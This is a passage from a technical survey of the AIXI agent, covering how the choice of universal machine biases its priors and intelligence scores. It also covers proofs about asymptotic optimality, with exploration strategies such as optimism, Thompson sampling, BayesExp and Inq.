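Leike and Hutter measure the bias by the size of a compiler, the number of extra bits that the new machine needs to run programs written for the old one. For the dogmatic prior, the compiler takes at most $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Seven bits give the original mixture a weight of 1/128. If $\nu$ gets the remaining weight, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008.

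The table compares the effect of such a bias on AIXI with its effect on the bounds for Solomonoff's predictor.

| Extra bits | Highest possible value of departing from $\pi$ | Increase in the limit on squared error | Increase in the limit on mistakes, deterministic sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 35 | 100 |

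Multiplying all weights by 1/128 adds only a small number to the prediction bounds, because they contain the logarithm of a weight, whereas the weight itself limits the value of departing.

Changing the machine can substantially weaken guarantees for prediction too. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to approximate one machine's mixture and tested on sequences weighted by another machine. The average-case guarantee keeps the same form, but its constants depend exponentially on the size of the compilers between the two machines. If $c$ bits are enough to translate in either direction, the machines' weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to $4^c$, which is 16,384 for 7 bits.

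### Tasks in which AIXI fails or succeeds

In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.05 and another always gives 1. An agent with a dogmatic prior for the first arm collects a total reward of 50 over 1,000 steps, when it could have collected 1,000. In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can likewise keep AIXI cycling forever through any loop of states that gives some reward.

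A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI predict sequences badly. For example, a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and all the others wrongly earns an average reward of 1/3. This is far above a threshold of 0.01, so AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior copies the policy, even though guessing by coin toss would get half the bits right. The guesses don't affect the sequence, but AIXI's mixture gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which they affect all later rewards.

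With a constant horizon of one step, AIXI does succeed in predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too short-sighted for the threat of hell to deter it. This explanation is not quite complete, because in $\nu$ a departure from the policy also loses the immediate reward. The agent succeeds because it evaluates each guess separately. It learns that the policy's next guess will be wrong, so the expected reward of that guess falls below 0.01 and the agent tries the other one. It then receives a reward of 1, which rules out $\nu$. An agent with a long horizon evaluates the policy's whole future, in which the correct third of the guesses keeps the average reward high.

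The choice of machine still matters for the short-sighted agent, because Hutter's limit on its errors is exponential in the complexity of the sequence. A machine that adds seven bits to that complexity multiplies the limit by 128. If the complexity was 20 bits, the limit rises from about 1 million errors to about 134 million, ignoring the constant.

Leike and Hutter's results apply to any Bayesian agent whose mixture contains environments that react to the agent, as long as the weights can be chosen freely. They name one exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with an effective horizon that grows without limit. In these processes the agent can always get back to every state, so there is no hell, and no choice of weights can make permanent punishment probable. Hutter's self-optimising theorem covers this class whatever the weights, but it doesn't cover AIXI, because AIXI's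 mixture also contains hells.

### Intelligence scores on different machines

The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value in a universal mixture, so it also depends on the choice of universal machine. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is true only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. They also describe the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice". The preference for simple environments does have a mathematical motivation, but it does not determine which machine to use.

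Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum when its score is measured with a different universal machine from its own. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on that measure, and a dogmatic prior for such a policy makes AIXI behave in nearly the same way. AIXI still has the maximal score when measured with its own machine.

One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. Let $a_1$ be AIXI's first action, and let $\nu$ be an environment in which $a_1$ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If the new mixture gives $\nu$ a weight of 0.999, every deterministic policy that starts with $a_1$, including AIXI, scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999. A deterministic policy's score then depends almost entirely on its first action.

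In the other direction, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of universal machine. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives all policies the same score, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because which policies count as intelligent depends on the machine.

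### The search for natural machines

Leike and Hutter prove that some universal machines make AIXI behave badly, but they do not prove that a standard programming language would. On an ordinary universal machine, the program for $\nu$ would have to contain descriptions of both $\pi$ and the mixture, so its weight might be very small. Programs of nearly the same length would give a high reward for the same departure from $\pi$. But a guarantee restricted to natural machines requires a definition of "natural", and no one has found a satisfactory one.

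One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine have short compilers for each other. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Judging by their figures, the requirement would probably not exclude dogmatic priors either. In one direction, the compiler takes 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the other, it takes a constant plus the bits needed to describe $U$, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which can be few if $\pi$ always repeats the same action.

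Another possible requirement is that the prior treat good and bad environments symmetrically. Shane Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetric prior in 2013, under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. Giving every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which all rewards are inverted, achieves this. Dogmatic priors can also meet this condition. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that $\xi$ is symmetric, and that $\nu$ copies $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent departs from $\pi$ after the first reward, it goes to hell if that reward was 1 and to heaven if it was 0. Inverting all rewards leaves $\nu$ unchanged, so a symmetric prior can give it any weight below 1. An agent whose first reward is 1 then has the same reason to follow $\pi$ as before.

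Müller tried to derive weights for the machines from how easily they imitate one another. His biased machine can imitate $U$ after reading a single bit, whereas $U$ needs about a million bits to imitate the biased machine. He therefore considered a random walk. After reading one bit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. The long-run share of time spent at each machine would be its natural weight, and machines that are hard to imitate would get little weight.

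These shares do not exist. Müller constructed an infinite series of universal machines. Along the series, the probability of moving from one machine to the next approaches 1 so quickly that the walk may never leave. He compares this to a computer virus, because each machine in the series imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller's other proof suggests that the difficulty is more general. A computable rule can rename all strings one for one, as a change of data format does. If every machine applies this rule to its output, the pattern of which machine imitates which stays the same, so the natural weights would have to give a string the same probability as each of its possible new names. There are infinitely many of these names, so the probability would be zero. For some restricted sets of machines the walk has stable shares, but renaming the outputs of such a set produces another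 set that could equally be called natural. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason.

His argument is against a unique weighting. Hutter had also suggested a more modest approach: list desirable properties and show that some universal machines have all of them. For AIXI it would be enough to find a class of machines that all lead to sensible exploration, even if the class were large and no machine in it stood out, and renaming doesn't rule this out.

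Recent papers deal with the choice of universal machine in several ways, mostly for prediction. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) takes a weighted average over all universal machines. He proves that the averages obtainable this way are exactly the universal mixtures. Averaging therefore doesn't single out one mixture, and the arbitrary choice of machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights. Young presents this as a partial answer to Hutter's problem, since any class of machines with special advantages for induction would have to restrict those weights.

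For a predictor, data can correct a poor choice of weights. Young shows that the average excess error per sequence tends to zero as the predictor sees more sequences from the same source. Data would not make a dogmatic agent abandon $\pi$, because the data it collects while following $\pi$ leave the weight of the threat unchanged.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone use one minimal machine by convention. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and count the interpreter as part of what they already know. This keeps the constants in the paper's prediction bounds small, but agreeing on a machine doesn't prove that AIXI explores well on it.

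Other authors accept only results that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions of its theory only those that don't depend on the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that it replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine, then proves that the universal prior treats an agent and its environment as related, whichever machine is chosen. On-policy convergence of AIXI's value estimates also holds for every machine. But AIXI's behaviour depends on the machine even at the first step, because for every possible first action there is a universal machine on which that action is the only optimal one.

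## Whether AIXI eventually acts optimally

If an agent makes an early mistake it cannot undo, its regret grows forever. More forgiving standards require only that the agent eventually act as well as its situation allows, whatever it did before. AIXI does not meet even these standards, whichever universal machine it uses.

### Forgiving past mistakes

In his early papers Hutter counted suboptimal choices. After each history $h_{<k}$ that AIXI produces, let $a^{\mu}_k$ be the action that an agent who knows $\mu$ would take from there. The expected number of AIXI's suboptimal choices in $n$ steps is

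$$D_n=\mathbb E^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}\big[\,\#\{k\le n : a_k\ne a^{\mu}_k\}\,\big]$$

In HeavenHell, $D_n$ is at most 1 if both agents break ties in the same way, although the regret can grow without limit. In OnlyOne, $D_n$ can reach $N-1$. Hutter claims that AIXI asymptotically learns every relevant environment, meaning that $D_n/n$ tends to zero.

This count treats a choice that loses 0.001 in value like one that loses everything. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use the gap in value instead. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

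$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\to0\quad\text{as }n\to\infty$$

If the policy or the environment involves chance, the convergence must hold with probability 1.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. For example, a policy might pull a bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its gap does not converge to zero, but summed over all steps, each wasted reward lowers the values by at most 1. The average gap over a million steps is therefore at most about 0.00002, and it keeps shrinking after that.

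Lattimore and Hutter could have set a stricter standard, such as requiring the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than $\log n$. They chose the weakest standard of this form that they thought still made sense. An agent in hell meets both standards, since no action could improve its situation. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable wherever mistakes can be permanent.

Solomonoff's predictor meets the strong standard on deterministic sequences. It makes at most $K$ mistakes on a sequence of complexity $K$, and after the last one the gap is exactly zero. This holds for every computable sequence and every discount function.

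### Orseau's refutation

AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau (2010) proved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuting a conjecture by Hutter. His result also covers agents with an infinite horizon and any static prior, meaning any weights that the designer fixes in advance and that change only by Bayes' theorem.

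Leike gives a short version of the proof. It starts with an environment $\mu$ in which exploring never increases the agent's reward. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "leave". Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving at step $t$ sends the agent on a detour without reward and then returns it to where it started. The detour is long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour takes 459 steps if the agent leaves at step 100, 688 at step 1,000 and 1,375 at step 1,000,000.

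Suppose AIXI left infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it left at step $t$, its true value would be at most $1/t$, because the detour uses up the rest. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of its value at these steps would also tend to zero. But AIXI always has the option of staying for ever, which has a value of 1/2 in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and never makes a wrong prediction, its weight never falls below its starting value $w(\mu)$, and therefore

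$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\;\ge\;w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\cdot\tfrac12\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,w(\mu)$$

This lower limit does not depend on $t$, so the estimate cannot tend to zero. AIXI must therefore leave only finitely often.

If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$, the limit is about 0.0000005, and $1/t$ falls below it after about 2.1 million steps. AIXI could keep exploring for longer than that, because its estimates may still be too high and on-policy convergence doesn't bound how long it takes to correct them.

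Let $T$ be a step by which AIXI has returned from its last detour. For any $s\ge T$, let $\nu_s$ be the environment that behaves like $\mu$ before step $s$ and gives a reward of 1 for every "leave" from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu_s$ as in $\mu$, so it takes the same actions and never leaves again. From step $s$ onwards, AIXI's value is 1/2, while the optimal value is 1.

The gap is exactly 1/2 at every later step, so its average does not tend to zero either. Hutter's count leads to the same conclusion, because every choice after step $s$ is wrong and so $D_n/n$ tends to 1. The program for $\nu_s$ consists of the program for $\mu$, the number $s$ and a few instructions. $T$ does not have to be computable, because the proof only needs a large enough $s$.

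Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. AIXI decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further is not worth the expected loss. A simpler agent at step 1,000 might believe that leaving either still leads to the detour or now gives a reward of 1 forever. If leaving still leads to the detour, it would reduce the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.0005. The agent should therefore leave only if it gives the change a probability of at least about one half. As in the two-arm example, it cannot learn whether the change has happened by staying.

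The proof needs very long detours because $w(\mu)/2$ is a very loose lower bound. If AIXI lost only a single reward by exploring, its value would stay close to 1/2, which would not contradict a lower bound of 0.0000005.

The theorem's only requirements on the prior are that its class contain all computable environments and that each of them have positive weight. The discount function must leave some weight on the future at every step, and it must be computable because the program for $\mu$ has to compute the length of each detour. Beyond that, the horizon may be constant or grow at any rate.

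Orseau returned to the result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concluding that AIXI can be suboptimal "in a certain sense", but that its behaviour is "still the most rational one". The behaviour is the most rational by AIXI's own probabilities, because the environments $\nu_s$ with $s\ge T$ have little weight compared with $\mu$, and an agent that kept leaving in order to succeed in all of them would lose nearly all its reward during each detour in $\mu$. AIXI's policy therefore has the highest average reward, but it fails completely to adapt in infinitely many environments.

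Hutter's qualifier about "relevant" environments avoids the problem only if such changes are irrelevant. The ever-longer detours are artificial, but it is quite ordinary for an option to be bad for years and then improve, as when a restaurant hires a better cook.

### A failure on every universal machine

The dogmatic prior also keeps AIXI from exploring, but only on a universal machine chosen for the purpose, which a critic can dismiss as unnatural. Orseau's theorem gives an environment in which AIXI fails for any universal machine, so a better machine can change where AIXI fails but cannot prevent the failure. The step $T$ at which AIXI stops exploring depends on the weights, so AIXI on a second machine might still be exploring at step $s$ and do well in $\nu_s$. It would then fail in some $\nu_{s'}$ that changes later. Every version of AIXI fails in infinitely many of these environments,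 although none of them makes all versions fail.

The dogmatic agent never explores because it expects exploring to lead to hell. In Orseau's environment, AIXI may explore for a long time and correctly learn that exploring has never been worthwhile. Its beliefs about $\mu$ can be almost perfect when it stops exploring.

AIXI lacks the experience it needs to act optimally, though it could use that experience if it had it. Leike states Hutter's self-optimising theorem with one policy producing the history and another taking over from it. If an exploration policy has gathered enough information about the whole class, the Bayes-optimal policy is close to optimal on that history. Leike considers an agent that explores until some step and then hands control to the Bayes-optimal policy. The step is difficult to choose because the agent would need to know $\mu$ to check that the Bayes-optimal policy's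 true value is already close to the optimum.

### What no deterministic policy can achieve

AIXI's failure would count for less if every other agent failed too. Lattimore and Hutter examined this for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They define a policy as a function that gives one action after every history, so their negative results concern deterministic policies only. They proved three:

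- For any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- For any discount function, no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- For the discount function $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program can compute it.

The construction for strong optimality resembles Orseau's, but here the agent has to stop exploring to meet the standard. In an environment $\mu$, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. A policy that is about to go down 29 times in a row therefore has a value of at most 0.374 in $\mu$, at least 0.126 below the optimum. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can allow this only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never again goes down 29 times in a row.

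The environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ until step $T$. After that, the 29th "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never completes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as in $\mu$ and its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that switched to "down" at any time would receive nothing for 28 steps and 1 from then on, which has a value of about 0.755. The policy's value therefore stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value forever.

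For another discount function, the length of the run depends on the step at which it begins. The program for $\nu$ must calculate this length, so the theorem assumes that the discount function is computable. Lattimore and Hutter think it likely that strongly asymptotically optimal policies exist for some incomputable discount functions, but that these functions are pathological.

The proof for computable policies is shorter. If a program computes $\pi$, a computable environment can run that program to predict $\pi$'s next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. In this environment $\pi$ always has a value of 0, while the optimal value is always 1.

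The same argument works against every computable predictor, but not against Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, because they are incomputable. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to build such an agent, but it doesn't explain why AIXI has weaker guarantees than Solomonoff induction.

Lattimore and Hutter add that the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world doesn't usually seem adversarial in this way. But if the environment contains another learning agent, the two agents could enter an arms race of growing complexity.

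They left open whether access to random bits could help a computable policy, though they thought it unlikely. Random bits do not help if a program can calculate the policy's action probabilities. With two actions, the environment can reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take, so the policy can expect at most about half of the available reward.

With the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, even unlimited computing power does not help. The weight remaining at step $t$ is $1/t$, and half of it lies in the next $t$ steps. At step 1,000,000, an agent therefore has to look a million steps ahead to cover half of that weight, and an environment can require a test of that length. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If a policy goes down at every step from $t$ to $2t$, its average gap over the first $2t$ steps is at least 1/64. A weakly asymptotically optimal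 policy can do this only finitely often, because its average gap must tend to zero.

After the last such test, the environment can again change in a way the policy never discovers. In the changed environment, choosing "down" from some step $t$ to step $2t$ makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. An agent that switches to "down" for good has a value of at least 5/8, whereas the policy has a value of at most 1/2. The gap is at least 1/8 from then on, so its long-run average is also at least 1/8.

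With geometric discounting, in contrast, weakly asymptotically optimal policies do exist, and Lattimore and Hutter construct one. AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in this setting, although other agents can be. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal.

### Why randomised policies can do better

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter later proved, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, that strong asymptotic optimality is possible. Their policy achieves it with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided the agent's effective horizon is bounded. The policy chooses some of its actions at random, which makes the result compatible with the earlier theorem, even though that theorem covers many of the same discount functions, such as $0.99^k$, and a smaller class of environments.

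A randomised policy for the up-and-down environments shows why this matters. Until it receives a reward of 1 for going down, it makes an independent coin toss at each step $t$, going down with probability $p_t=t^{-1/29}$ and up otherwise. Once it receives that reward, it goes down for ever.

The probability of 29 downs in a row starting at step $t$ is about $p_t^{29}=1/t$. The sum of these probabilities over separate blocks of 29 steps is infinite, so with probability 1 the policy completes infinitely many such runs. It therefore eventually finds the better reward in $\nu$, whatever the step $T$ at which $\nu$ departs from $\mu$, and takes it from then on. In $\mu$, which has no better reward to find, the gap at step $t$ is at most $p_t/2$, which tends to zero. The policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in $\mu$ and in every version of $\nu$.

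A deterministic policy cannot combine these two properties. Suppose someone tosses all the coins in advance and writes the results in an endless list, and a deterministic policy reads its actions from the list. It takes the same actions and collects the same rewards as the randomised policy. But just before a listed run of 29 downs, its value in $\mu$ is at most 0.374, because the run is certain to happen. The randomised policy's value at that moment is close to 1/2 if $t$ is very large, because it is an average over coin tosses not yet made, and a full run is very improbable.

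The policy with the list thus fails the strong standard in $\mu$ but still meets the weak one, because downs make up a vanishing fraction of its actions. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly asymptotically optimal policy is also randomised. They note that it would still be weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment if fixed Martin-Löf random sequences replaced its coin tosses.

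The policy must toss the coin again at every step. If it tossed once and then committed to 29 downs, its value would drop each time a run began, and runs would begin infinitely often. For the same reason, the 2019 agent never commits to completing a long exploration.

The tradeoff is that the simple policy converges extremely slowly. At step 1,000,000 it still goes down with probability 0.62, and this probability doesn't fall to 0.01 until step $10^{58}$.

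The bounded horizon separately ensures that, for any desired accuracy, explorations of one fixed length are long enough however long the agent has been running. With $1/(k(k+1))$, covering a quarter of the weight remaining at step 1,000,000 takes about 333,000 steps, and the required run grows in proportion to $t$. A policy that decides afresh at each step whether to explore, with a probability that tends to zero, would complete only finitely many such runs. The 2019 theorem does not cover this discount function, and Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result for it does not cover randomised policies. For $0.99^k$, a deterministic policy provably fails and a randomised one succeeds, and the difference is due entirely to the randomisation.

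None of this conflicts with the result on computable policies, because the 2019 agent uses a mixture over all computable environments and is incomputable.

AIXI cannot use random exploration, because exploring with a small probability would lower its expected reward under $\xi$. An agent that explores this way gives up Bayes-optimality to eventually succeed in every environment.

### The length of the horizon

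As the horizon grows, a failed trial of fixed length loses a smaller share of the achievable reward, as in the self-optimising theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes. But a longer horizon also justifies longer detours, so in the class of all computable environments the agent needs longer tests too. Leike's general condition is that an asymptotically optimal policy must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

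Whether a policy can do this and still be weakly asymptotically optimal depends on how fast the horizon grows compared with the agent's age. Leike cites a theorem by Lattimore that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows in proportion to time, as it does for every discount function of the form $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. If the horizon grows more slowly, such policies exist. The table covers deterministic policies in all deterministic computable environments.

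| Discount function | Steps that carry half the remaining weight at step 1,000,000 | Strongly asymptotically optimal policy | Weakly asymptotically optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^k$ | 69 | none | exists |
| $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$ | about 1,390 | none | exists |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 1,000,000 | none | none |

By Orseau's theorem, AIXI meets neither standard with any of these functions.

An agent that plans for an unlimited lifetime and counts all rewards equally needs no discount function, but it can postpone its reward forever. In Hutter's example, where $n$ days of work earn $n^2$ days of holiday, such an agent works forever and never takes the holiday.

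With a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to work for 11 days, rest for 121 and repeat. With 0.9999, it is to work for about 112 days and then rest for about 12,500. The working period keeps growing as the discount factor approaches 1. Every discounted agent eventually rests, and more patient agents spend a larger share of their days resting, but an agent that takes the limit of the discount factor before acting receives no reward.

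A discounted agent also has no reason to put off a holiday it has planned. Leike points out that the reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$ whatever the agent's age, so the relative weight of any two future days never changes. If resting on day 12 was part of the best plan on day 1, and events have gone as predicted, it is still part of the best plan when day 12 arrives. The immortal agent has no best plan, because any plan that includes a holiday can be improved by starting the holiday later.

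## Agents that explore enough, and what exploring costs

AIXI can stop exploring before it finds the best policy. Several other agents keep exploring and have been proven to eventually act optimally or nearly so. But an agent that explores this thoroughly will also try actions that can destroy it.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* contains a small example for comparing these agents. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. The agent doesn't know $i$. It assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to a change at step $i$, for $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ The discount factor is 0.9.

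At step 0, action 1 already gives a reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once has a value of about $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45\approx0.59$, which is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. The probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another trial is worth at most 0.455, however long the agent waits. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0 from then on. If action 1 starts giving a reward at step 200, the agent loses half of the available reward at every later step.

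### Optimism

An optimistic agent judges its options by the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) defines such an agent for a finite class of $N$ deterministic environments. Without using prior weights, the agent picks the environment $\nu^*$ with the highest attainable value and follows the optimal policy for $\nu^*$ until a percept contradicts $\nu^*$. It then discards all contradicted environments and chooses again from the rest.

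Every change of hypothesis removes at least one environment, so the changes must come to an end. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards that $\nu^*$ predicts. Its true value is then the value it expected, and no environment still on the list offers more. Since $\mu$ is on the list, it follows that

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})=V^{*}_{\nu^*}(h_{<t})\ge V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

The agent is therefore exactly optimal from that step on, even if $\nu^*$ is false. AIXI's lasting failures come from underestimating the best policy's value, which an optimistic agent never does while $\mu$ remains on its list.

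Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there are at most

$$\frac{N}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

such steps. For 100 environments, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 23,000, compared with $2\times10^{15}$ for MERL, which must also cope with randomness. The bound is still linear in $N$, as it must be for problems like OnlyOne.

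In a random environment, the percepts may never rule out a false hypothesis. For a finite class of $N$ such environments, the agent therefore removes a hypothesis when the probability it assigns to the percepts falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any hypothesis in the class. The agent may remove the true environment by bad luck, but each of the $N-1$ other hypotheses causes this with probability at most $z$. So with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, the agent's gap eventually falls below every $\varepsilon>0$ and stays there. For 100 environments and $z=0.0001$, this probability is at least 99 per cent.

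Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to compact classes, but the class of all computable environments is too large for it. In the example with the unknown change, suppose the change can come only in the first 100 steps. If it doesn't come, the optimist takes action 1 a hundred times and then switches to action 0. But if the change can come at any step, there is always a hypothesis that fits the observations and in which action 1 starts to give reward at the current step. The optimist then takes action 1 forever, and if the change never comes, it never receives any reward.

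### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling takes the prior weights into account by drawing a hypothesis at random. William Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* adapts it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws an environment $\rho$ with probability $w(\rho\mid h_{<t})$, follows the optimal policy $\pi^{\rho}$ for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The horizon must cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight, where $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero.

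Suppose each block in the example lasts 44 steps, which covers 99 per cent of the weight. After a failure at step 100, the chance of drawing an environment in which action 1 already gives a reward rises towards 1/103, so the agent tries the action again after roughly 103 blocks, or 4,500 steps. If the action now gives a reward, the agent keeps taking it. If not, the agent loses 22 in reward during the block and waits much longer before the next attempt, because the remaining alternatives have less weight.

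The theorem requires only that $\mu$ have positive weight. It states that the expected gap tends to zero:

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_T}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\to0$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy. The proof starts from on-policy convergence, which holds for any agent that learns by Bayes' theorem, and shows that here it also covers the best policy. The weight of $\mu$ does not tend to zero, so at every draw the agent has some chance of picking $\mu$ and following $\pi^{\mu}$. The consequences of $\pi^{\mu}$ therefore belong to the agent's own future, about which its predictions become accurate.

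The same holds for the optimal policy of any environment that keeps its weight. Suppose that $\nu$ has weight $w$, and that $D$ is the total variation distance between two environments' predictions of what $\pi^{\nu}$ would lead to over the next horizon. The agent follows $\pi^{\nu}$ throughout that horizon with probability at least about $w^2$, where the square is needed because the horizon may run into the next block and the agent would then have to draw $\nu$ twice. The two environments' predictions of the agent's own future therefore differ by at least $w^2D$. Since that difference goes to zero for environments that keep their weight, $D$ must go to zero too.

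For a typical draw $\rho$, once the remaining disagreements are small, it follows that

$$V^{*}_{\mu}\;\le\;V^{\pi^{\mu}}_{\rho}+3\beta\;\le\;V^{\pi^{\rho}}_{\rho}+3\beta\;\le\;V^{\pi^{\rho}}_{\mu}+6\beta$$

where $\beta$ can be as small as one likes. The outer inequalities hold because $\mu$ and $\rho$ agree about both policies, and the middle one because $\pi^{\rho}$ is optimal in $\rho$. The sampled policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

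The factor $w^2$ makes this a weak guarantee over any finite time. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, the predictions about the agent's own future would have to be accurate to about $10^{-14}$ for the argument to rule out a disagreement of 0.01. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and according to the paper, concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. If the change never comes in the example, the agent still returns to action 1 infinitely often, each time for a whole block. Early in such a block, the agent's value is close to zero, so the gap is nearly 1/2. These blocks become rare enough for the expected gap to vanish, but on almost every history the gap keeps returning to nearly 1/2. Two later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe the agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 theorem proves convergence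 in mean, which does not in general imply weak asymptotic optimality.

### Exploring for information

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike revised, decides directly whether there is enough left to learn. It measures what an agent learns from a series of percepts $h'$ by how far they shift the weights of the hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid hh')\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

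An agent can calculate how large a shift in its weights to expect, though not which way they will shift. Whenever some policy's expected information gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for about one effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

In the example, action 0 reveals nothing. Long after action 1 fails at step 100, trying it again has an expected information gain of about 0.055, so BayesExp does so once its threshold is below that. If action 1 fails again at step 10,000, the expected gain eventually rises to only about 0.001, and the agent waits until the threshold is below that.

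The prior must have finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. Each exploration uses up some of it on average, so explorations become rarer. Between explorations, the agent's beliefs about every course of action are approximately correct, including courses it doesn't take. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains that this makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal. BayesExp makes no random choices, so Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem for deterministic policies rules out strong asymptotic optimality.

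The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, explores for information too, but at random. It is the agent with which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves that the strong standard is attainable. For every number of steps $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain $G_m$, which the paper calls an expedition. At each step it takes the first action of this expedition with probability

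$$p_m=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G_m\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It may also take the next action of an expedition that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps earlier, with the probability calculated at that starting point. The first term in the brackets keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. If no expedition comes up, Inq takes AIXI's action.

Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition, so its value doesn't drop sharply when an expedition begins, as Thompson sampling's does. But Inq almost never completes a long expedition. If an expedition lasts $m=10$ steps, Inq follows it at each step with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so it completes the expedition with a probability of at most $4\times10^{-31}$, unless other expeditions happen to prescribe the same actions. For $m=459$, the limit is about $10^{-3666}$.

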